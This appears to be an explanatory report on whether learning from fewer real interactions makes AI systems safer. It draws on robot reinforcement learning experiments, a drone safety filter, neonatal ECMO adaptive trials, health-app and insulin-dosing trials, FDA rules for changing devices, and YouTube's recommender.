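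The trained Ethernet policy took a median of 66 time steps, compared with 146 for human operators and 228 for the frozen model. The frozen model often touched the port, backed off and tried again. The trained policy pushed the connector in with one fluid movement, and if that failed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector, which no demonstration had shown. The reward depends only on success, so pressing harder carries no penalty as long as the connector goes in. *RL Token* reports no counts of collisions or damage, so it is unclear whether the trained policy was gentler or rougher than the frozen model.

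### Success, robot time and human help

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, changed how this type of learner uses an operator's corrections. When an operator takes over in RL Token, the stored record replaces the frozen model's proposal with the operator's action. BEE keeps both and trains a network to predict how a person would correct any given proposal. The network also predicts how much such corrections vary in each part of the action, such as the movement of one joint. The learner then has to satisfy

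$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

where $a_i$ is one of the $D$ parts of the action, $\hat a_i$ the predicted human correction, $\sigma_i$ its predicted variation and $\varepsilon$ a fixed limit. When the task was to plug in a phone charger, corrections varied about three times as much on the least consistent joint as on the most consistent one. Because the formula squares $\sigma_i$, the same deviation counts about nine times as much on the most consistent joint.

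The researchers compared BEE with their own version of RL Token and with DSRL, a 2025 method that chooses only among movements the frozen model could already produce. Each method had 90 attempts per task on a real robot. The figures in brackets are the share of control steps in training when a person was controlling the robot.

| Task | Starting policy | DSRL | RL Token | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
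| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 93% | 58% (22.5%) | 100% (12.2%) |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% (62.1%) | 85% (17.0%) |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 32% | 73% (85.3%) | 90% (65.3%) |

BEE did best on every task and needed less human control than RL Token. However, RL Token had fewer attempts here than in its developers' own tests, which gave it 400 to 1,000. With about three times as much data, RL Token reached 97 per cent on the charger. Zhao, Yan and colleagues measured training in attempts, not hours, but 90 attempts at the snack task, at 30 to 60 seconds each, would take 45 to 90 minutes without resets. BEE succeeded in all 60 charger trials, but 60 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of almost 5 per cent.

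The charger results also show that a robot with good prior knowledge can fail more often for a while once it starts to learn. The starting policy succeeded in 90 per cent of trials, but the success rate fell to 58 per cent after 90 attempts with RL Token, a drop that a count of training steps doesn't reveal.

How fast a method learns also depends on what it starts with. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents SiLRI, which keeps the robot close to human corrections in situations where people act consistently. It reached 90 per cent success in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, a version of SERL in which a person corrects the robot during training. In the BEE comparison, however, neither SiLRI nor HIL-SERL ever hung up the snack packet, and the operator was in control for more than 90 per cent of the steps. Both methods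 train a new policy without a pretrained robot model, and 90 attempts at this long task weren't enough.

A program can also do the operator's job. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, when the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the demonstrated path, a planner brings it back to within 5 mm. If the arm gets stuck near the target, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The demonstration avoided obstacles, so staying near its path also helps prevent collisions. Each of the six tasks took 8 to 45 minutes of training to reach 50 successes in 50 trials. HIL-SERL took 6 to 70 minutes and was faster only on USB insertion.

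When the researchers removed the recovery step but kept guiding the robot along the path, the robot learned less well than with plain SERL, because the guidance could lead it into positions where it was about to get stuck.

### Why an intervention rate is not a harm rate

BEE's lower intervention rates don't necessarily mean that training was safer. Operators in that study took over when the robot was about to fail in a way it couldn't recover from. That is a sign of trouble, but such a failure may be harmless, as when a snack packet slips out of reach.

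People also intervene for other reasons. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. People tended to step in when the robot had made little progress, or lost ground, over the preceding steps. The quality of its latest action was nearly the same whether or not they stepped in. Someone who intervenes this way will often rescue an arm that is stuck but harmless, and may ignore a brief, hard knock during a successful attempt.

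Because the rate counts control steps, one ten-second correction adds as much to it as ten one-second emergency stops. A rescue that prevents harm also raises the rate. BEE's lower rates mean that it needed less work from the operator, which is useful, but they are weak evidence that it was less dangerous.

### Boxes, soft arms and supervisors

In these experiments, much of the protection comes from measures that don't depend on how fast the robot learns:

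- Workspace limits: for USB insertion in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, the gripper could move at most 3 cm to each side, 16 cm down and about half a degree in rotation from its starting pose.
- Limits on what the learner controls: for the charger and cloth tasks, BEE could change only the joints of the right arm. For the snack task, the frozen model kept control of the gripper.
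- Compliant control: a compliant arm gives way when it meets resistance, like a spring, and doesn't force its way to the commanded position. SERL includes a controller of this kind.
- Supervisors: an operator can take over at any moment in RL Token, BEE, SiLRI and HIL-SERL.

Some of these limits also help the robot learn, because they leave it less to explore. *RL Token* reports that HIL-SERL failed on the Ethernet task, and attributes the failure to the faster control rate and the lack of a box limiting the robot's movements.

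A box doesn't prevent every kind of damage, because an arm within 3 cm of its target can still crush a plug against the edge of a socket. To know how well these protections worked, we would need counts of collisions, broken parts or excessive forces. *RL Token*, *BEE* and *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* report no such counts. Shithil and Liu's USB experiment is an exception, since they counted unsafe events for each method.

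### A safety filter for a small drone

An older drone experiment did measure both safety and performance. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied a *safety filter*, a program that checks each command before the drone carries it out. The filter uses an approximate model of the drone and a bound on the model's error to predict a short time ahead and check whether the drone could still reach a safe state after the proposed command. If not, it substitutes the closest command that passes the check. SOOPER also overrides risky actions, but it hands control to a cautious policy.

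Engineers often add such a filter only after training. The researchers used it during training as well, in three ways. It corrected unsafe commands, it picked starting positions from which the drone could stay safe, and each correction reduced the reward:

$$r^{\alpha} = r - \alpha\,\lVert u - u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the command the policy proposed, $u_{\text{safe}}$ is the command after filtering, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, a policy can learn that a command was dangerous without breaking a limit.

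The policies were trained in simulation, then flew a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, around a figure of eight five times for each setting. The highest possible return was 375.

| Training method | Training steps that broke a limit (simulated) | Return on the real drone |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 47.7% | 263.5 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking a limit | 14.3% | 311.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 11.9% | 314.2 |
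| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 6.3% | 316.1 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 2.7% | 305.5 |

At the strongest setting, violations fell from 47.7 to 2.7 per cent of training steps, and the return rose from 263.5 to 305.5. A simple penalty for breaking a limit, without any filter, raised the return slightly more, to 311.7, so the filter mainly helped by cutting violations further. Some violations remained because the filter could exceed a limit slightly when it would otherwise have found no acceptable command.

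The filter also made learning more sample-efficient. In a harder, simulation-only task, learners with the filter and safe starting positions reached a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions than the standard learner. With all three changes, violations fell from 82.8 to about 0.2 per cent of training steps. The extra computation made each training step take about five times as long.

Part of the improvement in return comes from training the policy under the conditions in which it is used. The final tests used the filter, even for policies that had trained without it. In the harder task, the standard policy scored 222 without the filter and 200 with it. The policy trained with the filter at $\alpha = 1$ scored 214 with it but only 31 without it, because it had learned to rely on the corrections. Safety therefore depends on using the policy and filter together, and removing the filter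 could be dangerous even if training had no safety violations.

### Speed or prior knowledge?

The drone both learned faster and broke fewer limits because its designers had supplied a model of how it flies. Prior knowledge could also explain much of the link between fast learning and safety in other robots. A pretrained policy gives a robot less to learn and keeps it from moving wildly. Robots that learn fast would then tend to be safer even if learning fast did not itself make them safer.

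*RL Token* contains a small test of this explanation. The researchers removed only the frozen model's proposal, a piece of prior knowledge, from the actor's input. On the Ethernet task, the robot eventually performed as well as before, but it learned more slowly and failed significantly more often during training, as the explanation predicts. It also drifted away from sensible movements early on and sometimes behaved very strangely. A failure here meant that the robot didn't insert the cable, though, which isn't necessarily an accident.

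Invented figures for four robots show how misleading the resulting pattern can be.

| Robot | Actions needed | Harmful events per 10,000 actions | Events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, fast algorithm | 20,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Pretrained, slow algorithm | 40,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Untrained, fast algorithm | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Untrained, slow algorithm | 200,000 | 10 | 200 |

Across the four robots, those that learn in fewer actions also have fewer accidents per action. Switching to a faster algorithm halves the total number of accidents by halving the number of actions, but it does not change the number of accidents per action. Pretraining reduces the total fiftyfold, because it cuts the number of actions needed by a factor of five and the number of accidents per action by a factor of ten.

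To isolate the effect of learning speed on accidents with real hardware, researchers would have to give two robots the same starting policy, limits and supervisor, and change only how quickly they learn. They could vary the number of network updates per action and count accidents until both robots reach the same success rate. The comparison of BEE and RL Token comes fairly close, since both started from the same frozen model. But they also used human corrections differently, and nobody counted accidents.

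### Does efficiency lead to more practice on hardware?

Greater efficiency in using a resource can lead people to use more of it in total, which economists call the *rebound effect*. A more economical car makes driving cheaper, so people may drive further. Similarly, if robots can learn a task in an afternoon, companies may train them on hardware for many tasks they would otherwise have left to simulation or not attempted. If each task needs a tenth of the practice but robots learn twenty times as many tasks, total real interactions double.

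Developers want robots to learn during ordinary work. Physical Intelligence suggests that RL Token's training could run during deployment. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which deploying more robots improves their shared policy, which improves later deployment.

In an experiment from May 2026, 16 two-armed robots practised eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea, while operators could step in when necessary. Four hours of practice produced about 60 hours of robot data across the fleet, or 6.5 million actions at 30 a second. The average score reached 95 per cent. On the four longest tasks, it rose from 79 per cent after training on stored data alone to 91 per cent after practice with the fleet.

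*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots that learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. In one working day, the fleet logged 660 robot-hours and 9,834 attempts. At about 3,500 recorded steps per attempt, that is about 34 million steps, roughly 760 times as many as in RL Token's Ethernet training. The policy imitates the robots' own successful attempts, so the method isn't strictly reinforcement learning. It gives extra weight to successful movements in situations like those that came before a failure. Operators reset the scene, labelled each attempt and watched for danger, but didn't correct the robots' movements.

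The success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. The gain depended on the size of the fleet. With the same practice time per robot, a policy trained with 16 robots reached only 86.7 per cent, and one trained with eight did worse than the policy it started from. Results like these give companies a reason to train with more robots.

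Large fleets also run into faults that a small experiment would probably miss. During the day, 30 incidents interrupted 22 of the 96 robots. Computing or network problems caused 19 of them, and hardware faults in the chassis, joints, batteries or sensors caused nine. The other two involved robots that weren't ready. Nine hardware faults in 660 robot-hours is one every 73 robot-hours, so a laboratory that trained a robot for 15 minutes at a time would see one about every 290 sessions.

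Neither fleet study proves that efficiency caused robots to practice more. Cheaper robots and better pretrained models could have led to larger fleets even without more efficient learning, and the studies can't show how much training would have happened with slower methods. More practice also doesn't necessarily cause more harm. If the 96 robots had failed at the starting policy's rate throughout, their 9,834 attempts would have included about 2,050 failures, compared with about 160 at the final policy's rate. If robots are going to pack phones all day anyway, learning from that work adds no interactions and may make later ones safer.

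The rebound therefore increases total harm only if the amount of practice grows by a larger factor than the harm per interaction falls. The fleet studies measure the growth in the amount of practice well, but the fault log in *Learning from Fleet Experience* records interruptions to data collection. If a robot dropped a phone and carried on working, the log would list a failed attempt at most and would not show whether the phone broke.

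## What happens when a learning system treats live patients?

A system that learns from live patients has to treat some of them before it has learned which treatments work. Developers can accept a few dropped phones while a robot learns to pack them, but in medicine each real interaction is a decision about somebody's treatment.

Doctors faced this problem in clinical trials long before modern reinforcement learning. One response is *response-adaptive randomisation*, in which each patient's chance of receiving a treatment depends on how earlier patients fared. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the 1930s. It notes that trials still rarely use the method, and that opponents often point to a 1985 report on 12 newborn babies.

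### The Michigan trial

*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) compared two treatments for babies whose lungs were failing. Conventional care meant a ventilator and drugs. The newer treatment, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), pumps blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, which lets the lungs rest. It requires drugs that stop the blood from clotting, and some babies bleed into the brain.

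The trial admitted only babies who, in the doctors' judgement, had at least an 80 per cent chance of dying under conventional care. The doctors didn't want to withhold ECMO from every second baby, so they used a *randomised play-the-winner* rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment.
2. For each new baby, a statistician draws a ball at random and puts it back. The ball decides the treatment.
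3. If the baby recovers, the statistician adds a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, the new ball is for the other treatment.
4. Once the urn has gained ten balls of one kind, randomisation ends and later babies get that treatment.

The first baby received ECMO and survived, which raised the next baby's chance of receiving ECMO from one half to two thirds. The second baby received conventional care and died, which raised the chance to three quarters. The next eight draws all assigned ECMO, and all eight babies survived. Two more babies then received ECMO under the stopping rule and survived. In total, all 11 babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional care died.

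The rule needs outcomes that arrive quickly, and it can't respond to later ones. Three of the 11 survivors died after leaving hospital. One had a defect in the veins of the lungs, one had a muscle disease, and one had suffered a brain haemorrhage during ECMO.

### Why the result failed to convince

The trial showed that very sick babies could survive on ECMO, but it gave almost no evidence of how they would have done without it. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, reports that critics said the only baby in the comparison group was the most severely ill of the 12. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies with a similar condition survived on a modified form of ventilation. An exact test that allows for the urn rule gave a one-sided p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

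The shortage of comparison patients was partly bad luck, but the rule made it likely. Suppose that ECMO always succeeds and conventional care always fails. Every baby then adds an ECMO ball, whichever treatment the baby receives, so baby number $i$ has a chance of $1/(i+1)$ of conventional care. The expected number of comparison patients among the first ten is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{11} \approx 2.0$$

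and the chance of getting at most one is 36 per cent. The greater the benefit of the new treatment, the fewer patients the rule leaves for measuring it. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Under the same assumptions, three pairs would have raised the expected number to 3.1 and cut the chance of getting at most one to 13 per cent.

After the trial, eight more babies received ECMO and survived, bringing the total to 19 out of 19. The Michigan team calculated with 99 per cent confidence that at least 78.5 per cent of babies survive with ECMO. This is overwhelming evidence for ECMO if at most 20 per cent survive with conventional care, but Ware points out that the team published no data to support that figure.

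Past death rates can be a poor guide to how many patients will die under the same treatment in a trial. At two hospitals in Boston, 11 of 13 babies with severe disease had died under conventional care in 1982 and 1983. When those hospitals ran their own trial, 4 of the 10 babies given conventional care died. With such small groups, the difference could be chance, and Ware's team had picked the 13 by searching the records for a group with high mortality.

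### The trials in Boston and the UK

The Boston trial, which began in 1986, kept the odds even for longer. Ware and medical colleagues assigned babies in balanced blocks of four until one group had four deaths, then gave every later baby the other treatment. Ware preferred this to gradually shifting the odds, because a gradual shift can keep assigning an occasional baby to the treatment that already looks worse for a long time.

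| Trial | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional care |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, randomised phase | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Boston, after randomisation | 1 of 20 | none treated |
| UK | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

When randomisation stopped in Boston, the evidence for ECMO was already fairly strong. Ware assumed no initial preference between the treatments and calculated an 89 per cent probability that ECMO was better, 10 per cent that the two were equal and 1 per cent that ECMO was worse.

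Doubts remained, and *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) reports on 185 babies enrolled from 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995. About half were assigned to referral for ECMO, and 84 per cent of those received it. The risk of death was 45 per cent lower among babies assigned to referral (95 per cent confidence interval 23 to 61 per cent). The organisers stopped the trial early on the advice of an independent data monitoring committee. A later Cochrane review, *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, concluded that ECMO saves lives without increasing severe disability among survivors, though its overall effect is unclear for babies with a hole in the diaphragm.

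### Patients in the trial and patients after it

The urn rule benefited the babies in the Michigan trial. Equal groups would have put six of the 12 on conventional care, and at the death rate the doctors expected, about five of those six would have died. Only one baby in the trial died.

The early evidence was too limited to settle whether ECMO was better than conventional care, so the Boston and UK trials assigned another 102 babies to conventional care, and 58 of them died. If the 92 in the UK trial had died at the same rate as its ECMO group, about 30 would have died instead of 54. Macrae and Field (2016) recall in *Our study 20 years on* that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back the wider use of ECMO. The small comparison groups may therefore also have harmed babies in hospitals that waited for better evidence.

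Not all of this can be blamed on the urn. The UK trial also examined disability at one year, which no trial of 12 babies could have measured well. The critics may also have asked for too much evidence. In a comment printed with Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the Michigan results and earlier records were already enough, so assigning babies in Boston to conventional care was unethical.

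Robertson and colleagues distinguish individual ethics, which concerns the patients in a trial, from collective ethics, which concerns everyone who might later need the treatment. The balance between them depends on how many later patients there are. If a disease is so rare that most of its patients join the trial, it makes sense to favour the treatment that is ahead. Hospitals in many countries might adopt ECMO, which made a convincing comparison more valuable. An adaptive trial can enrol more patients to make up for lost precision, and Robertson and colleagues note that this may still benefit patients more overall.

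The Michigan rule was sample-efficient at choosing a treatment, which took only ten babies, but very inefficient at measuring how much better that treatment was. Bandit theory describes the same conflict between low regret and fast identification, but here regret is counted in deaths instead of lost reward.

### Learning from 140 decisions per person

Most systems that now learn from patients make far less dangerous decisions, such as whether to send a message to a patient's phone. They also make many decisions for each person, whereas a trial like Michigan's makes one.

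*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, a system that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes, it decides whether to send a prompt. A toothbrush with sensors then measures the brushing. The reward combines the quality of brushing with a penalty for prompts that are likely to make later ones less effective. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people, each for 70 days, so the system made only 140 decisions per person.

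That is too little data to learn much about one individual. Suppose that a prompt adds ten seconds of brushing on average, that brushing times vary with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and that the system sends a prompt half the time. After a week, one person has supplied 14 decisions, and the estimated effect has a standard error of

$$\frac{2 \times 60}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 32 \text{ seconds}$$

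which would hide an effect of ten seconds completely. With 40 people, there are 560 decisions and the standard error falls to about 5 seconds.

Oralytics therefore pools its data. Every Sunday it fits one model to everybody's records and uses it for all participants in the following week. The model uses each person's recent brushing and app use, but it predicts the same response for any two people in the same situation. If one person finds the prompts annoying and brushes for ten seconds less as a result, Oralytics will probably keep sending them. Pooling improves sample efficiency for the group but serves people who differ from it less well. It also means that a bad update would reach every participant at once.

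The rule for sending a prompt is a version of *Thompson sampling*, a bandit method named after the statistician who first proposed response-adaptive randomisation. In situation $s$, the probability of a prompt is

$$\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\rho\big(f(s)^{\top}\beta\big)\right]$$

where $f(s)$ is a list of numbers that describe the situation, $\beta$ is the weight on each of them, and $f(s)^{\top}\beta$ is the estimated benefit of a prompt. The system doesn't know the true weights, so it averages over a probability distribution that narrows as data arrive. The function $\rho$ converts the benefit into a probability. In the standard method it jumps from zero to one as soon as the benefit is positive, but Oralytics uses a smooth curve, so a small change in the estimate can't switch the policy from one extreme to the other.

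*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of statistical problems in such systems, explains that when a pooled system with an oversimplified model uses the standard jump, the policy for a given person may never settle down, however many people join. Researchers then have trouble drawing reliable conclusions from the data. Pooling can help the learner choose well, but, like the method used in Michigan, it can also make the results harder to interpret. Even with a smooth policy, it ties each person's treatment to everybody else's results, so the usual statistical tests, which treat people as independent, are generally invalid.

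### How HeartSteps changed between trials

Several people who wrote the survey have also worked on HeartSteps, which suggests short walks to people who want to be more active. The project has spread the learning over several trials.

The first version didn't learn during its trial. At each decision point it sent a suggestion with a fixed probability of 60 per cent, and researchers used the results to estimate when suggestions led to more steps in the next half hour. The second and third versions learned online, separately for each person. For these versions, the researchers used data from the first trial to choose which features of a situation to include, set the initial estimates and build a simulator to compare candidate algorithms.

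The researchers also simplified the learner's task. A suggestion can have delayed effects, such as tiring someone of the app, but one person's records were too few and too noisy to estimate them reliably. The researchers instead estimated these effects once, from the first trial, and added the result to the reward. The estimate was probably somewhat wrong for the later trials, which enrolled people with raised blood pressure rather than healthy but inactive adults, but using it kept the learner from fitting noise.

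The later versions also kept the probability of a suggestion away from zero and one, which the Michigan urn did not. If the limits were 20 and 80 per cent, a person with 140 decisions would on average get a suggestion at least 28 times and no suggestion at least 28 times. The limits probably reduced participants' reward a little, because the system sometimes had to take the action that looked worse, but they let researchers compare the two actions afterwards. This trade-off is much harder to justify when the worse action may be fatal than when it is an unwanted message.

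Gazi and colleagues draw on experience like this to recommend using data from earlier deployments, deliberately choosing simpler models, and sharing information between people, preferably with some room for individual differences. They also recommend redesigning the algorithm between deployments, since populations, sensors and treatments change. They warn against relying on regret guarantees. A learner with such a guarantee can still perform very badly early on, when it has little data, and nobody can measure its true regret in practice because the best policy is unknown.

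### What protected the participants

Sample efficiency let Oralytics learn something useful in 70 days, but most of its protection against harm came from other sources. The possible harm was small to begin with. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, list the main dangers as too many prompts, which may burden people until they drop out, and too few, which would deprive them of the benefit. They add that when an action can have harmful side effects, as with a drug, the trial itself must restrict which actions are available in each state.

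Staff checked every day how many prompts each person had received and called the engineers if the number was too high or too low. The system also had *fallback rules* for technical faults:

- Each morning it prepared a schedule for the next 70 days. If a phone failed to fetch the new schedule, it followed the last one.
- If the system couldn't build a schedule, it chose each action with a probability of one half.
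- If new data were missing or malformed, it stored them but didn't learn from them.

The last rule keeps the system from learning something false from a broken sensor. Such faults are common enough to plan for. In the main trial, an engineering problem corrupted the saved data of 7 of the 79 participants.

Everybody in that trial used the learning system, so its results can't show whether people brushed better than they would have with a fixed schedule. A randomised trial was due to begin in spring 2025.

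### Insulin for 16 patients

Insulin dosing is a harder test because an overdose can lower blood sugar enough to cause unconsciousness or death. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes.

The system explored in a model of patients, which Wang and colleagues fitted to the records of 12,981 people over about 120,000 days of treatment. They also trained its policy to imitate doctors' doses, which kept it within a reasonable range. Like the sepsis policies, it needed no experiments on patients during training, and it could have inherited errors from the records. Unlike those policies, it was then tested at the bedside, in stages.

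Wang and colleagues first compared the system's doses with those of 15 doctors for 40 past patients, using an expert panel's choices as the standard. The system was off by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. Specialists then reviewed its plans for 20 current patients. When they reviewed the plans again at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5 per cent, more than the first time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. Trust is useful if the advice is good, but it can also make doctors less likely to catch a bad dose.

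The system then guided treatment for 16 patients for five days each, without a comparison group. Doctors reviewed its recommendations and adopted 90.2 per cent of them.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time in the target range, 3.9–10.0 | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 3.9 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Average glucose fell considerably, while time below the target range stayed at about 18 minutes a day. No patient had an episode of low glucose severe enough to require treatment.

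These results are encouraging but limited. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, so ordinary care would probably have lowered it too. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, but the true rate could still be as high as 17 per cent of patients, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The doctors also didn't accept a tenth of the system's recommendations, so the results reflect their decisions as well as the system's. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had accepted them all.

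Learning from a large set of records and imitating doctors both helped the system start with competent doses, but a doctor still had to approve every dose. The trial doesn't show how quickly the system could learn from a new patient, or whether learning this way would be safe.

### How many such trials are there?

Few trials involve a system that learns from live patients, and nobody seems to keep a complete count. Gazi and colleagues name five recent trials of reinforcement learning for personalised health support, three of them in papers from 2025. Those three include Oralytics and a pilot study that aimed to reduce cannabis use among young adults. Their survey isn't systematic, so three is a minimum for 2025, and it doesn't give a figure for 2026.

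Papers on medical reinforcement learning are more common than trials, and the two are easy to confuse. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) presents an insulin system that learned from the records of 5,228 patients. Its doses were closer to the reference doses than clinicians' were, but these comparisons aren't a trial of treatment. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, likewise developed a dosing model from glucose-monitor data, and neither system learned while treating people.

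### Rules for a device that keeps changing

In a trial, researchers can fix the learning algorithm and let it change the policy. American rules for publicly funded trials required the Oralytics team to register the trial's design, including the algorithm, in advance, and a university ethics board approved the protocol. Changing the algorithm halfway through would have made it unclear what the trial had tested.

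A product on the market raises a different problem, because a regulator authorises the version it has reviewed. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer get certain changes authorised in advance. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

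- A description of the changes, including whether people or software will make them and whether every device will get the same ones.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining the system, testing each new version and releasing it, with pass marks set beforehand.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

A version that fails its tests should not be released, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also describe how it will monitor the device after an update and tell users what has changed. The guidance sets no standard for how fast a system learns.

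Faster learning would therefore help little under these rules unless developers could also test the system faster. Robots that update every night pose the same difficulty. To show that severe low-glucose episodes occur less than once per 1,000 patient-days, a hospital with 20 such patients at a time would need about 150 days without an episode. An insulin system that retrained every month would have changed five times by then.

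Testing is even harder when the system adapts to individual patients, because each patient ends up with a slightly different version and no version treats enough people to be tested alone. A manufacturer can instead test the rule that produces all the versions and the limits that none of them may cross, such as a maximum dose.

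## Does sample efficiency matter for safety in recommender systems?

Cutting the number of real interactions prevents much less harm in a recommender system, which picks the videos, posts or products a person sees next, than it does with robots or patients. A hospital testing an insulin system may have 20 patients at a time, and one bad dose can kill. A recommender system may serve billions of people, and most bad suggestions waste a few seconds of someone's time.

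A single recommendation can do serious harm, for instance by showing a violent video to a child. If one in a million recommendations did this, a platform that made a billion a day would cause 1,000 such cases daily. But many of the harms that worry researchers build up over weeks of use and come from a *misspecified reward*, a reward signal that differs from what its designers want. Clicks and watch time are typical examples, because a person can watch for three hours and regret it.

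A recommender platform has plenty of data overall but little about each person, who has seen only a tiny fraction of the catalogue. Sample efficiency here therefore mostly means learning from few interactions what one person will respond to.

### How YouTube's system learned from its logs

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described a reinforcement learning system that YouTube was using to choose among millions of videos. It was one of many programs that nominated candidates, and a separate model ranked the nominations before users saw them. It learned as follows:

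1. A neural network summarises what the user has watched so far. This summary is the state.
2. The policy gives every video a probability and nominates a set of them.
3. The system records what the user does. A video that the user ignores earns nothing, and the reward for a click includes the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours.
4. The records enter training within 24 hours, and an updated policy later replaces the old one.

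The logs come from earlier versions of the policy and from other recommenders, so they overrepresent the videos those systems showed often. To correct for this, the learner weights each record by $\pi(a \mid s)/\beta(a \mid s)$, the same ratio used to evaluate sepsis policies from past records. $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of showing the video, and $\beta$ is an estimate of how often the old systems showed it.

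Chen and colleagues illustrated the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old system showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the new policy chooses each item in proportion to its reward times its old frequency, so it picks the best item only 4.5 per cent of the time and earns 5.5 points on average. With the correction, it learns to pick the best item every time.

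A single lucky view can give a very large weight to a video that the old systems rarely showed, just as a rarely used dose can look perfect because the five patients who received it survived. The researchers therefore capped the weight at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced watch time by 0.52 per cent.

YouTube shows many videos at once, so the learner also multiplies each update by

$$\lambda_K = K\,(1-\pi(a \mid s))^{K-1}$$

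where $K$ is the number of videos in the set. With $K = 16$, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the policy hardly ever picks and below 0.1 for one that it picks 30 per cent of the time. Once a favourite is likely to appear on the page anyway, the learner stops promoting it and leaves room for others.

The researchers tested these changes in *A/B tests*, which give two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users. The basic correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most popular ranks. It didn't measurably change watch time, but people watched 0.53 per cent more videos. The correction for sets then raised watch time by 0.85 per cent, while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains can't be added together, because each improved version became the baseline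 for the next test.

Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos watched as a sign that people enjoyed the service more. That may be true, but compulsive viewing would also have raised the number.

### Deployments in 2026

Recent papers still measure success mostly by clicks, time spent and purchases. *GenRec* (2026) describes a recommender for the home page of the Chinese retailer JD. A version trained only to imitate past behaviour raised clicks by 8.5 per cent and transactions by 7.3 per cent over the existing system. Adding reinforcement learning brought the gains to 9.5 and 8.7 per cent, and JD then fully deployed that version. In a week-long test in March, the method in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) raised the time people spent by 0.23 per cent. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), on a short-video service in Brazil, reports a 0.37 per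 cent gain in usage time per device, its core product metric.

The need to learn from little data can lead designers to choose a worse reward. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a live-streaming recommender whose developers chose to optimise clicks because they are more frequent and stable than follows or gifts, and so easier to predict. Follows and gifts are also imperfect signals, but they take more commitment than a click. A company that picks whichever signal its system can learn fastest will tend to favour frequent, impulsive actions over rare, considered ones.

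### What exploration costs users

Exploration in a recommender means showing people items whose appeal is uncertain. Chen and colleagues ruled out picking videos purely at random because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations. Their system filled some places with its most probable videos and drew the rest at random from a longer list of likely ones. This randomisation did not significantly change watch time. When they also trained a model on data from the 5 per cent of users who received the randomised recommendations, watch time among those users rose by 0.07 per cent.

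*Online Matching* (2023) measured how exploring new uploads more aggressively affected engagement. The experiment split a pool of about ten million recent videos into ten parts and tested one part on 6 per cent of user traffic. Overall engagement fell by 0.05 per cent, or about two seconds per hour if engagement means viewing time.

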